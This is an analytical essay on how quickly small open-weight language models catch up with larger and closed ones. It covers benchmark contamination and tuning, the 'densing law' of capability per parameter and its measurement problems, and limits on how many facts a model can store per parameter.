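In an early outside check, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* page listed the model at 52 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) identifies OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, as the first closed model to reach 51. On that index, a model that fits on a home graphics card was therefore at most about five months behind the frontier.

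Thinking Machines Lab followed in November with Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26.4 billion parameters and needs about 20 GB of memory. The model passes each token through its middle layers three times, which allows more computation without more parameters. The lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the model solved 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the best result of any open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters.

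The table compares four small models with older models that they matched or passed. The scores in the first three rows come from Epoch AI, and those in the last row come from Artificial Analysis.

| Small model | Older model | Measure | Scores, small and older | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium, 14 billion | GPT-4 (June 2023), about 1.8 trillion by Epoch AI's figure | GPQA Diamond | 33% and 31% | 10 months |
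| EXAONE 4.0, 32 billion | o1, size unpublished | GPQA Diamond | 74% and 75% | 7 months |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, 35 billion | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025), 671 billion | Epoch Capabilities Index | 144.9 and 142.2 | 9 months |
| Inkling 2 Mini, 26 billion | Inkling-Small, 276 billion | Intelligence Index, version 5 | 20 and 13 | 4 months |

Phi-3 Medium's match with GPT-4 is unconvincing because GPQA questions have four options, and neither model scored much above the 25% expected from guessing. LM Arena users preferred GPT-4, which was rated 1,275 against Phi-3 Medium's 1,201. That gap corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Google's small model Gemma 2 27B passed GPT-4's rating a year after GPT-4's release. EXAONE's match with o1 is more convincing, since the two were also within 2 points on MMLU-Pro and the Intelligence Index. But all these tests were at least partly public.

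### Public and private tests

If small models do well partly because developers prepare them for known tests, they should do worse on tests whose questions are secret. A 2026 comparison tested for this pattern in open-weight models of any size, using nine public and eight private benchmarks. Open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

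The comparison set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured how long after a closed model an open model crossed each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. There were about 110 such measurements. Both the public and private gaps were smallest around the release of R1 and have grown since.

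Test preparation may not explain the whole difference between the two groups. Several private benchmarks run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty setups at those companies can lower a model's score. OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark, FrontierMath, and that access could have helped closed models. All three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests were private, so some of the difference might reflect weaker reasoning in open models. The comparison also didn't separate small open models from large ones. Epoch AI's warning suggests the difference would be at least as big for small models, but this is an inference.

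### How contamination and tuning raise scores

Contamination means that test questions, often with their answers, end up in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because people post and discuss public benchmarks on the web pages that developers collect. Suppose a model can solve 50% of a benchmark's questions without memorization and has memorized the answers to a random 20% of the whole benchmark. It would have solved half of the memorized questions anyway, so its score rises by 10 points, to 60%.

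Such a rise could hide several months of lag. From GPT-4 in June 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the leading GPQA Diamond score in Epoch AI's data rose by about 2 points a month. An undeserved 10 points would therefore make a model look about five months closer to the frontier, which is slightly more than the difference between the public and private gaps.

Contamination shortens the apparent lag only if it helps the follower more than the leader. One reason to expect this is that a model that matches a record a year later has usually learned from newer web pages, which contain another year of discussion of the test. If its developer used distillation, the training data may also include a teacher model's answers to the same or very similar questions.

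Tuning can have the same effect without leaked questions. A developer can train on thousands of tasks that resemble a benchmark, or make many versions of a model and release the one with the highest score. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a model with a true ability of 60% will typically score 3 or 4 points too high or too low by chance. If a developer tested 20 equally good versions and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 6 points too high on average. In practice, versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the advantage is smaller.

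Distillation makes it cheap to tune a model for a narrow skill, as the 2023 experiments with ChatGPT's answers showed. The student does gain the skill, but a benchmark that tests only that skill will overstate how closely the student matches its teacher. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, thinks the methods for raising scores are far better understood than those for building good tests: "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard."

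Companies with many paying customers can see where their models fail in everyday work and use that to improve them. A small laboratory that gives its model away gets less of this feedback and depends more on benchmark scores for attention. The gap in everyday work may therefore be larger than even private benchmarks suggest, though nobody has measured it well.

### Newer and longer tasks

Developers have had less time to prepare for new kinds of tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists two from the autumn of 2026. Open models trailed by about seven months on questions about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture, and by six to seven months on a group of cybersecurity benchmarks. Both figures fall between the public and private lags of the 17-benchmark comparison. The leading open models were again large.

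The most informative change for small models was to the Intelligence Index itself. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of private or held-out material from 20% to 40%, saying this was to prevent gaming, and dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly reached its ceiling. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share to 60% and added longer tasks, such as writing a code change that a real project's maintainer would accept. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one, whose parameters were still unreleased, widened from 3 points to 12.

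Qwen3.8-27B fell from 52 on the August version of the index to 20 on the new one. Most models fell, so the drop alone proves little, but Qwen also fell relative to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini went from 59 to 31, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), so Qwen's score went from 88% of Gemini's to 65%. This could mean that Qwen had benefited more from familiar tests, but harder tests also tend to widen the relative difference between a weaker and a stronger model. The new tests are both less familiar and harder, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

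Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares Qwen with another small open model, built by a Chinese recruitment platform's research team.

| Test | Best model in October 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Nanbeige4.3-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 58 | 20 | 20 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office work) | 78% | 48% | 53% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code changes, private) | 46% | 15% | 11% |
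| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 67% | 6% | 30% |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 68% | 15% | 7% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics, private) | 72% | 4% | 16% |

The two models have the same overall score but very different strengths, so a claim that a small model "matches" a larger one means little unless it specifies the task. Qwen's 6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is far below the 73.0 that Alibaba reported for command-line coding in August. The tests and settings differ, and the newer test is probably much harder, so the gap doesn't prove Alibaba's number wrong, but it does suggest that a high score on one set of command-line tasks may not carry over to another.

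Small models can still compete with larger ones on new tests. Nanbeige scored the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5, a current closed model, on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4.0. Sonnet was running at medium effort, a setting that limits how much it writes. At maximum effort, Sonnet reached 42% on FrontierCode, almost four times Nanbeige's score. Even smaller models are making progress. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis reported an overall score of 11 for MiniCPM5, a Chinese model with 15 billion parameters, compared with 6 for Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer.

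Inkling 2 Mini's lead over Inkling-Small is good evidence that small models can overtake much larger ones, since both scores come from the new, mostly private index. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) described the older model as comparable to one with 975 billion parameters. However, neither of those larger models was at the frontier, and Inkling 2 Mini needed far more text to do better. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that it averaged about 152,000 output tokens per task, compared with about 37,000 for Inkling-Small. Counting the repeated layers, Inkling 2 Mini uses 5.4 billion parameters per token, and Inkling-Small 12 billion. By the 2N rule, Inkling 2 Mini used almost twice as much compute to write its answers as Inkling-Small, which is ten times its size.

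## How fast is capability per parameter rising?

Inkling 2 Mini is one example of a small model overtaking a larger one. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company ModelBest, tried to turn many such comparisons into a single rate. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, they estimated that the highest capability density among open models doubles about every three months. They called this trend the densing law, after Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published an updated version of the paper in November 2025.

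### From a score to an effective size

Measuring density requires reference models of many sizes. Training them all would be too expensive, so Xiao and colleagues trained six small ones, with between 5 million and 828 million parameters, and extrapolated. They trained each model on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, drawn from the data used to train their own MiniCPM-3-4B model.

Models this small mostly guess on hard benchmarks, so their scores say little about how larger ones would do. Their loss is more informative. For every test question, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write out a worked solution, and they measured how well each small model predicted that solution and the correct answer. They then fitted a formula for the loss, L:

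L = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the data. The first term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the second shrinks as it trains on more tokens.

A second formula converts the loss into a benchmark score, S. To fit it, the researchers used finished MiniCPM-3 models and versions saved partway through training, with sizes from half a billion to tens of billions of parameters:

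S = c / (1 + exp(−γ × (L − l))) + d

This S-shaped curve is flat where the loss is high and scores are near chance, steep in the middle, and flat again near the maximum score. The constant d is roughly the chance score, c + d is the maximum score, and l is the loss at the midpoint. A lower loss should give a higher score, so γ has to be negative.

Finding the density of some other model means working through both formulas backwards. Its score gives the loss that a reference model with the same score would have:

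L = l − (1/γ) × ln(c / (S − d) − 1)

That loss gives the effective parameter size, on the assumption that the reference model trained on D₀ = 1 trillion tokens:

effective size = ((L − b × D₀^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α)

density = effective size / actual size

The table uses an invented multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25% and the highest possible score is 90%. The formulas are L = 0.6 × N^(−0.3) + 0.2, with N in billions, and S = 65 / (1 + exp(8 × (L − 0.6))) + 25.

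| Size of reference model | Loss after 1 trillion tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.80 | 36% |
| 8 billion | 0.52 | 67% |
| 16 billion | 0.46 | 74% |
| 64 billion | 0.37 | 81% |
| 128 billion | 0.34 | 83% |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 87% |

If a company releases an 8-billion-parameter model that scores 74%, its effective size is 16 billion and its density is 2.

### The trend

Xiao and colleagues calculated densities for 29 open base models, meaning models that have not yet gone through post-training. The oldest was Meta's first Llama, from February 2023. They used scores on MMLU, BBH (hard reasoning tasks), MATH (mathematics problems) and two sets of short programming problems, taking them from the developers' own reports where possible.

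The first Llama had a density below 0.1, so a reference model with less than a tenth of its parameters would have done as well. Google's Gemma-2-9B and the team's MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the record densities:

ln(density) = A × t + B

Here t is the number of days since the first Llama came out, and the density is the highest any model had reached by then. The fitted value of A is about 0.0073, so density doubles every ln(2) / 0.0073 = 95 days. The preprint's summary rounds A to 0.007 and gives the doubling time as 3.3 months. MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched or beat Mistral-7B about four months after Mistral's release with 35% of the parameters, close to the 40% or so that the fitted line implies.

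The journal version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. The trend therefore held with only a slight slowdown after 22 models were added, although the same team made both estimates.

If density doubles every 3.5 months, it doubles 12 / 3.5 = 3.4 times a year, which multiplies it by about 11. At that rate, a result that takes 70 billion parameters today would take about 6.5 billion a year from now. The preprint's doubling time of 3.3 months gives a yearly factor of about 12.

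This calculation assumes that the 70-billion-parameter model is on the record line, but very large models usually fall below it. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the best open models of 2024, but it was not the densest. Small models can overtake a model below the line sooner than the law suggests. For example, Qwen 3.5 Flash passed DeepSeek-R1 on Epoch AI's index after nine months with one-nineteenth of its parameters, whereas the law alone would imply about one-sixth.

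### More training per parameter

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to more and better training data. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The reference models are always trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a developer can raise density just by training longer.

In the invented example, suppose a developer uses the reference recipe to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. If β is 0.3, the model's loss falls to 0.41, which corresponds to an effective size of 33 billion and a density of about 4. By the 6ND rule, the training run took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while a 33-billion-parameter reference model with the same score would have needed only 2 × 10²³. The developer has quadrupled the density by using 3.6 times as much compute, without improving the recipe.

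In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a blog post mainly about a different paper, Sturgeon and Chan (2026) ask whether the growing amount of compute used to train small models could explain the whole law. It probably can't, because the first Llama was already trained on more than 1 trillion tokens and still had a density below 0.1. Still, the question shows that density is a poor guide to how much compute it takes to create a given capability, though it is a good guide to how much memory is needed to run it.

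### Weak points in the measurement

Sturgeon and Chan call the densing law "suspicious for many reasons". They object that the team calibrated the law with its own tiny models and didn't control for obvious confounders, and they accuse the team of using statistical tricks to make the result look more significant. They make these remarks in a footnote, without supporting analysis. The method itself does create several problems, but nobody has published a calculation of how much they matter.

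Density estimates for larger models depend on extrapolating the reference curve far beyond the models used to fit it. The largest of those had 0.83 billion parameters and at most about 50 billion training tokens. Gemma-2-9B's density of 3 means that it matched the predicted performance of a hypothetical reference model with 27 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. That model would be 33 times as large as the largest real one and take about 650 times as much compute to train. The researchers checked that their second formula, which converts loss to score, could predict the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters. But that check didn't test the step from size to loss, where the long extrapolation occurs.

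Scores also become less informative near the top of a benchmark. In the invented example, going from 8 to 16 billion parameters adds more than 6 points, while going from 64 to 128 billion adds less than 2. An extra point from test preparation would raise a model's density by about 11% in the middle of the scale and by almost half near the top. A model scoring above 87% would have no effective size, because even an infinitely large reference model couldn't reach that score after 1 trillion tokens. Xiao and colleagues expect models to reach the top of the current benchmarks soon and recommend updating them. Updates are necessary, but densities from the old and new benchmarks would not be strictly comparable.

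Low benchmark scores also make one of the paper's side findings less reliable. The researchers report that density grew 50% faster after ChatGPT's release than before it, with A rising from 0.0048 to 0.0073. This comparison uses only MMLU, and the earlier growth rate depends on models older than Llama, which the researchers left out of the main study because most couldn't get meaningful scores on the benchmarks. When a model scores close to guessing, a small change in its score can imply a large change in its effective size.

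The trend line also describes only record-setting models, so it doesn't show how quickly typical small models improve. A record can never fall, so a rising line will tend to fit a series of records well, which makes the reported R² of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit) less impressive than it looks. As companies release more models, the best one also becomes more likely to do well partly by luck.

The team also has a stake in the result. Five of the preprint's ten authors work for ModelBest, which develops small models, and MiniCPM-3-4B is one of the two models the paper singles out for high density. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Gemma, a competitor's model, did equally well. However, MiniCPM-3-4B trained on the same collection of data as the reference models, so its lead over them must come from something other than the data, such as longer training, a different recipe or errors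 in the extrapolation.

### Training for the test

Xiao and colleagues left out chat models because the data used to tune them may resemble the test questions. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem, since many developers now mix such data into pretraining.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much this matters. It split 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those trained before and after November 2023. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

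The researchers then trained every model further on the same data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones. The gap between them shrank to half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from chance.

The newer models had apparently become better at taking multiple-choice tests, and memorized answers weren't the main reason for their advantage. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, old and new models did equally well when the researchers checked which answer a model gave the highest probability as a continuation, but the newer models pulled ahead when the same questions came with a list of options to choose from. The researchers could also reproduce the newer models' advantage among older models by giving the practice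 data to only some of them.

These results cover roughly the same period as the densing law preprint, and both studies use MMLU. They suggest that the first Llama's very low density was partly due to a lack of practice on the test task, which a little further training could have fixed. Density would still have risen without this effect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models with equal compute, not equal size, and a newer model of a given size has usually been trained on many more tokens, so it should still do better when all models get the same practice. But most of the remaining rise would then come from more training compute per parameter, and little from better methods.

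The study doesn't cover today's reasoning models, and reinforcement learning may have brought gains that practice on old models couldn't match. It is still the best evidence against equating an elevenfold yearly rise in density with an elevenfold improvement in how well developers can train a model.

### Why distilled models had lower density

Xiao and colleagues found that compressed models usually had lower density than the larger models they came from, even though distillation helps a small model learn more from the same data. Developers made Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B (removing its less important parts) and then using distillation. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B were distilled from Gemma-2-27B. Of these five models, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from.

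Distillation can help even when the student is less dense than its teacher. A developer who needs a 3-billion-parameter model wants to know whether distillation produces a better one than ordinary training, which comparing the student's density with the teacher's doesn't show. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter teacher has a density of 2 and its 3-billion-parameter student a density of 1.5. If ordinary training would have produced a 3-billion-parameter model with a density of 1, the student performs like an ordinary model with 4.5 billion parameters.

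Xiao and colleagues suspect that developers train compressed models too little. According to Tsinghua University, fully trained models made by the same process should have the same density whatever their size. By that reasoning, a student with lower density would be undertrained. This is plausible for some compressed models, since people often compress a model to avoid a long training run. Zhang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter student, for example, was trained on only 126 billion tokens after pruning. Alternatively, very small models may lose some abilities out of proportion to their size, in which case more training would close only part of the gap.

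The comparison also covers only base models, so it doesn't measure students that learn from reasoning traces during post-training, as DeepSeek-R1's did. Many current reasoning models were distilled this way. Gemma-2-9B, a distilled model, is one of the densest in the study, so distillation contributed to the record densities that the law describes. But the density formula divides only by the student's parameters and doesn't include the resources used to build the teacher.

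### Independent estimates

Nobody appears to have repeated the full procedure with another laboratory's reference models, but a simpler method gives a similar rate. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), RAND researcher Puri used results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face. Puri averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks and tracked the size of the models that passed a given average. The size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Each benchmark showed a similar pattern on its own.

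This method doesn't need reference models or extrapolation, so it avoids the most obvious technical objection to the densing law. Test preparation could still inflate the scores, and Puri warns that many researchers suspect developers of overfitting their models to such benchmarks. Puri used the 25th percentile of size among the models that passed, so a quarter of them were smaller. People often upload many modified copies of a popular small model, and enough of these could lower the percentile without any further progress. The 35% target was also fairly modest, since the best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%.

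Prices offer another check, because a smaller model should cost less to run. Xiao and colleagues found that the cheapest model at least as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022 and $0.075 in August 2024. The price fell 267-fold, halving about every 2.6 months, which is faster than the law implies. They credit the difference to more efficient software for running models. Cheaper hardware adds little over such short periods. They calculate that, with chips doubling in performance per dollar every 2.1 years, the largest effective size a buyer can run for a fixed price doubles every 88 days.

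Other price comparisons give much lower rates. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, performs about as well as the original GPT-4 on many benchmarks and costs about one-fifteenth as much, by Puri's figures. That is a fourfold fall per year over roughly two years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues for open-weight models at a fixed GPQA Diamond score. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found prices fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

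At that rate, the price halves about every seven months. The estimate is based on a few open models over a short period, so it can't refute the densing law, and prices depend on competition and profit margins as well as model size. A harder benchmark probably accounts for some of the difference. GPT-3.5's level was easy to reach by 2024, and progress on a test usually looks fastest once many companies have learned to do well on it.

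### How long the trend can last

Judging by record scores on familiar benchmarks, capability per parameter rose roughly elevenfold a year between early 2023 and early 2025. Xiao and colleagues expect this rate to continue for a considerable time because companies keep investing in better models, but the projected gains soon become hard to believe.

| Time from now | Growth in density | Size needed to match a 70-billion-parameter model |
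|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11-fold | 6.5 billion |
| 2 years | 116-fold | 600 million |
| 3 years | 1,250-fold | 56 million |

A model with 56 million parameters would take up about 110 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. It would be smaller than four of the six reference models, most of which scored at about chance on the benchmarks. Better training could no doubt make a model of that size much more capable, but to match a 70-billion-parameter model on MMLU it would have to store facts from dozens of academic subjects. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found no improvement over time in how many rare facts a model of a given size can recall, so the law already fails for those facts.

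Training data, the main source of past growth, is also running short. Meta used about eleven times as much for Llama 3 as for the first Llama, released 14 months earlier. Two more increases of that size would require about 1,700 trillion tokens, while the largest amount in the European Commission's examples is 36 trillion. Developers can reuse data, generate more with other models or turn to reinforcement learning, but none of these is certain to produce the same rate of improvement.

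Small models can also raise their scores by writing longer reasoning traces. Density counts only parameters, so it leaves out this extra computation. Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing parameter counts with the FLOP a model uses to produce its answers. Inkling 2 Mini would look less impressive on that measure, since it used more compute to write its answers than the larger model it beat.

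## What does a small model fail to hold?

A longer reasoning trace can partly make up for a model's small size, but it can't supply a fact the model never stored. How far small models can keep catching up on an ability therefore depends partly on how much of it consists of stored facts rather than skills.

### Facts and skills

A fact takes up space in a model if nothing else the model has learned implies it. If a museum could have opened in any of 500 years, picking out the right year takes log₂(500), or about 9 bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. Some knowledge of history might save a bit or two, but no training method can store 1,000 unrelated opening years in much less than 9,000 bits. Each parameter holds a limited number of bits, so a collection of facts requires a model of some minimum size.

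Skills can be far more compact than facts. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers with up to ten digits would have 10²⁰ entries, but the rule for adding digits and carrying fits in a few lines of code. There must be some smallest model that can program well or solve hard mathematics problems, but nobody knows how to calculate its size, and developers keep getting such skills into smaller models.

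Most useful abilities combine skill and factual knowledge. A programmer needs to reason about what a program does, which is a skill, and to know the names and quirks of many software libraries, which are mostly facts.

### How much a parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information models store by training them from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The researchers drew these details at random, so they could calculate how much information each person added. A birth date, chosen from 67,200 possibilities, takes about 16 bits, and a university, chosen from 300, takes about 8. Each person's details take about 48 bits in total, plus a few for the name. The largest collection had 20 million people, or about a billion bits.

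Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's remaining errors to calculate the minimum information it must have stored. After enough training, this came to about 2 bits per parameter in models of many shapes and sizes. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, which is an eighth of the space its parameters occupy at two bytes each. Sixteen billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which they estimate very roughly at under 14 billion bits.

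Real small models recall much less than that, and the same experiments suggest why. Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored only 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell another twentyfold. Marking the useful text, much as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, reduced that loss to about twofold. Developers may therefore be able to fit more facts into a small model, up to the limit, by preparing its data better.

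Compression can lower the limit. Storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but storing it in 4 bits, a common choice on home graphics cards, cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, or 0.7 gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter model. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one compression method, and others may reduce capacity less.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model trained on random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, shortens the encoding of its training data. A token chosen at random from 1,024 options normally takes 10 bits to record. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, recording it takes 1 more bit, so the model must hold the other 9. The researchers kept adding data until the total number of bits the model held stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest model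 in their table of capacities had only 6.9 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with billions is a long extrapolation.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which models memorized random labels. Its result was much lower.

| Source | What the models memorized | Bits per parameter | Implied capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
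| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about invented people | 2 | 2 GB |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.6 | 3.6 GB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 | 0.8 GB |

The constant depends on the task and the training setup, but in all three cases capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Even at the highest figure, a model's capacity is tiny next to a modern training set. At 2 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B could store only about one bit for every 900 tokens it trained on. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorize individual examples until they reach capacity, then memorize less and learn more general patterns.

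### Recall of rare facts

These experiments used artificial data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI, tests what real models recall. It uses 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Li set the tiers using six models of increasing strength. For instance, a question belongs to tier 3 if a 32-billion-parameter model answers it correctly and a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't. Tier 7 contains questions all six models got wrong.

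Tier 1 includes the capital of Norway, tier 3 the year of the Battle of Hastings, tier 5 the founding year of Eliot, Maine, and tier 7 the country that contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). Many of the harder questions are about a computer scientist's field and one paper, colleague or institution connected with that person.

Li has revised the paper since its first version in April 2026. The latest version drops 89 faulty or ambiguous questions and scores a model by its average accuracy across the tiers. For 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the best fit is

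score ≈ 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(N)

where N is the number of parameters in billions and the score is a percentage. An 8-billion-parameter model should score about 39%, and one ten times as large about 55%. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, the total count predicts the score better than the active count. Such a design saves computation, but the model still needs memory for all the parameters that hold its facts.

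Li then checked whether newer models do better at the same size, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Scores rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the rise could easily be chance. If capability density doubled every 3.5 months on this test too, each doubling should help as much as doubling the model's size, which adds about 4.5 points, so scores should rise by 1.3 points a month. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, scored 43.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, from 2026, scored 44.1%.

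The top of the interval is about 4 points a year, nearly as much as a model would gain from doubling in size each year. The interval therefore allows for a modest improvement but rules out one close to the elevenfold yearly rise in density.

Li also collected developers' published scores on four well-known benchmarks and estimated how they changed over time for models of equal size.

| Benchmark | Models | Change per year at equal size |
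|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | +0.4 points |
| MMLU | 30 | +7 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | +10 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | +24 points |

The more a benchmark depends on reasoning, the faster small models have improved on it. Preparing models for the tests could explain some of the gains, and ten models are too few to conclude much about SimpleQA, but we would expect this pattern if distillation can compress skills but not facts.

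Distillation seems to follow the same pattern. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student, trained on R1's reasoning traces, scored 57.2%, compared with 56.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, the model it started from, and 70.3% for R1. The student had learned to reason much more like its teacher but had picked up almost none of the teacher's extra facts. R1's traces were mostly on mathematics and programming and probably contained few of these facts. Different teacher outputs might transfer more of them, up to the student's capacity.

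Li's line describes typical models, and some models score above it. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but scored 74.8%, which the line would predict for a model with 1.5 trillion. The line also reflects what developers choose to train on. Li found that models recall a fact more often when many documents state it, even if its subject is less famous. For well-known places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%, presumably because few of the texts that mention a famous bridge say when it opened.

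### The replication

Li's first version attracted attention mainly for its estimates of closed models' sizes, including 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan reran the analysis with Li's code and published the results on the forum LessWrong. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong. One question asks which country Cape Simpson is in. The listed answer is "Greenland", but Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

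They also found a mismatch between the paper's scoring and its code. The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, which could push a model's score on a hard tier below zero. According to the paper, these scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This helped the smallest models most, because they often guess wrongly. Their scores rose from about −39% to 5%, while those of the largest models rose from 51% to 57%. Because the scores of small and large models were now closer together, each extra point at the top implied a much bigger increase in model size.

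After Sturgeon and Chan corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, and the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 41 trillion to 4.7 trillion. They don't trust the new figures either, and take the size of the change as evidence that the method is unreliable for closed models. In a reply to *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Li agreed that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". Li's revised paper no longer subtracts points for wrong answers, so the scoring discrepancy is now irrelevant. It gives GPT-5.5 a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

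The finding about time held up much better. Sturgeon and Chan repeated the test while accounting for differences between developers and between model families. They also left out reasoning variants and the open models that Li had used to set the tiers, and tried both ways of scoring. In every test, the score at a given size changed by at most 0.4 points a month in either direction, well below the 1.2 points that the densing law would have implied for the first version's scores.

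Refusals are another possible source of error, but they probably don't explain the result. Some newer models decline to answer far more often than their predecessors, and the revised scoring treats a refusal like a wrong answer, which could hide a real gain in knowledge. However, the first version penalized wrong answers more than refusals and also found no gain.

### A limit on the densing law

The benchmarks behind the densing law include few obscure facts, and the law tracks record-setting models, while Li's analysis describes the average model. As Sturgeon and Chan argue, the flat trend in recall of rare facts therefore shows that the law doesn't extend to such recall, but it doesn't refute the law on the tests it was meant to describe.

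The number of facts a model can store per parameter limits how far it can shrink without losing abilities that depend on facts. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model has an ability that draws on 10 billion bits of facts. At 2 bits per parameter, storing those facts takes 5 billion parameters, so the model can shrink at most fourteenfold, however compact its skills become. At the rate the densing law predicts, the model would shrink past that limit in just over a year. After three years it would have 56 million parameters, which could hold only 14 megabytes of facts.

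### Searching and reasoning instead of remembering

A search tool lets developers keep facts on a disk instead of in the model's parameters. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words by Allen-Zhu and Li's count, or roughly 27 gigabytes of plain text, so someone running a small model at home can store all of it on a cheap memory stick. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2023 finding by Mallen and colleagues that looking up less popular facts works where a model's memory fails. Li's questions test memory alone, so small models' low scores on them are weak evidence of how those models would do with a search engine.

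Looking up a fact takes more computation than recalling it. By the 2N rule, an 8-billion-parameter model uses 8 × 10¹³ FLOP to read a 5,000-token document. An 80-billion-parameter model that recalls the answer uses 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP to process a question and answer totaling 100 tokens. The small model needs a tenth of the memory for its parameters but five times the computation.

A model also has to recognize when it lacks a fact, and training seems to matter more for this than size. Li looked at the hard questions that models failed to answer correctly. Google's smaller Gemma models gave a wrong answer in 89 to 97% of these cases and admitted ignorance in the rest. The smallest versions of GPT-5 gave a wrong answer in only 3 to 4%, while the older and presumably larger GPT-4.1 did so in 98 to 99%. A small model can evidently learn to say that it doesn't know, and that would be a good time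 to start a search. These questions don't test whether it can choose a good query or judge the results.

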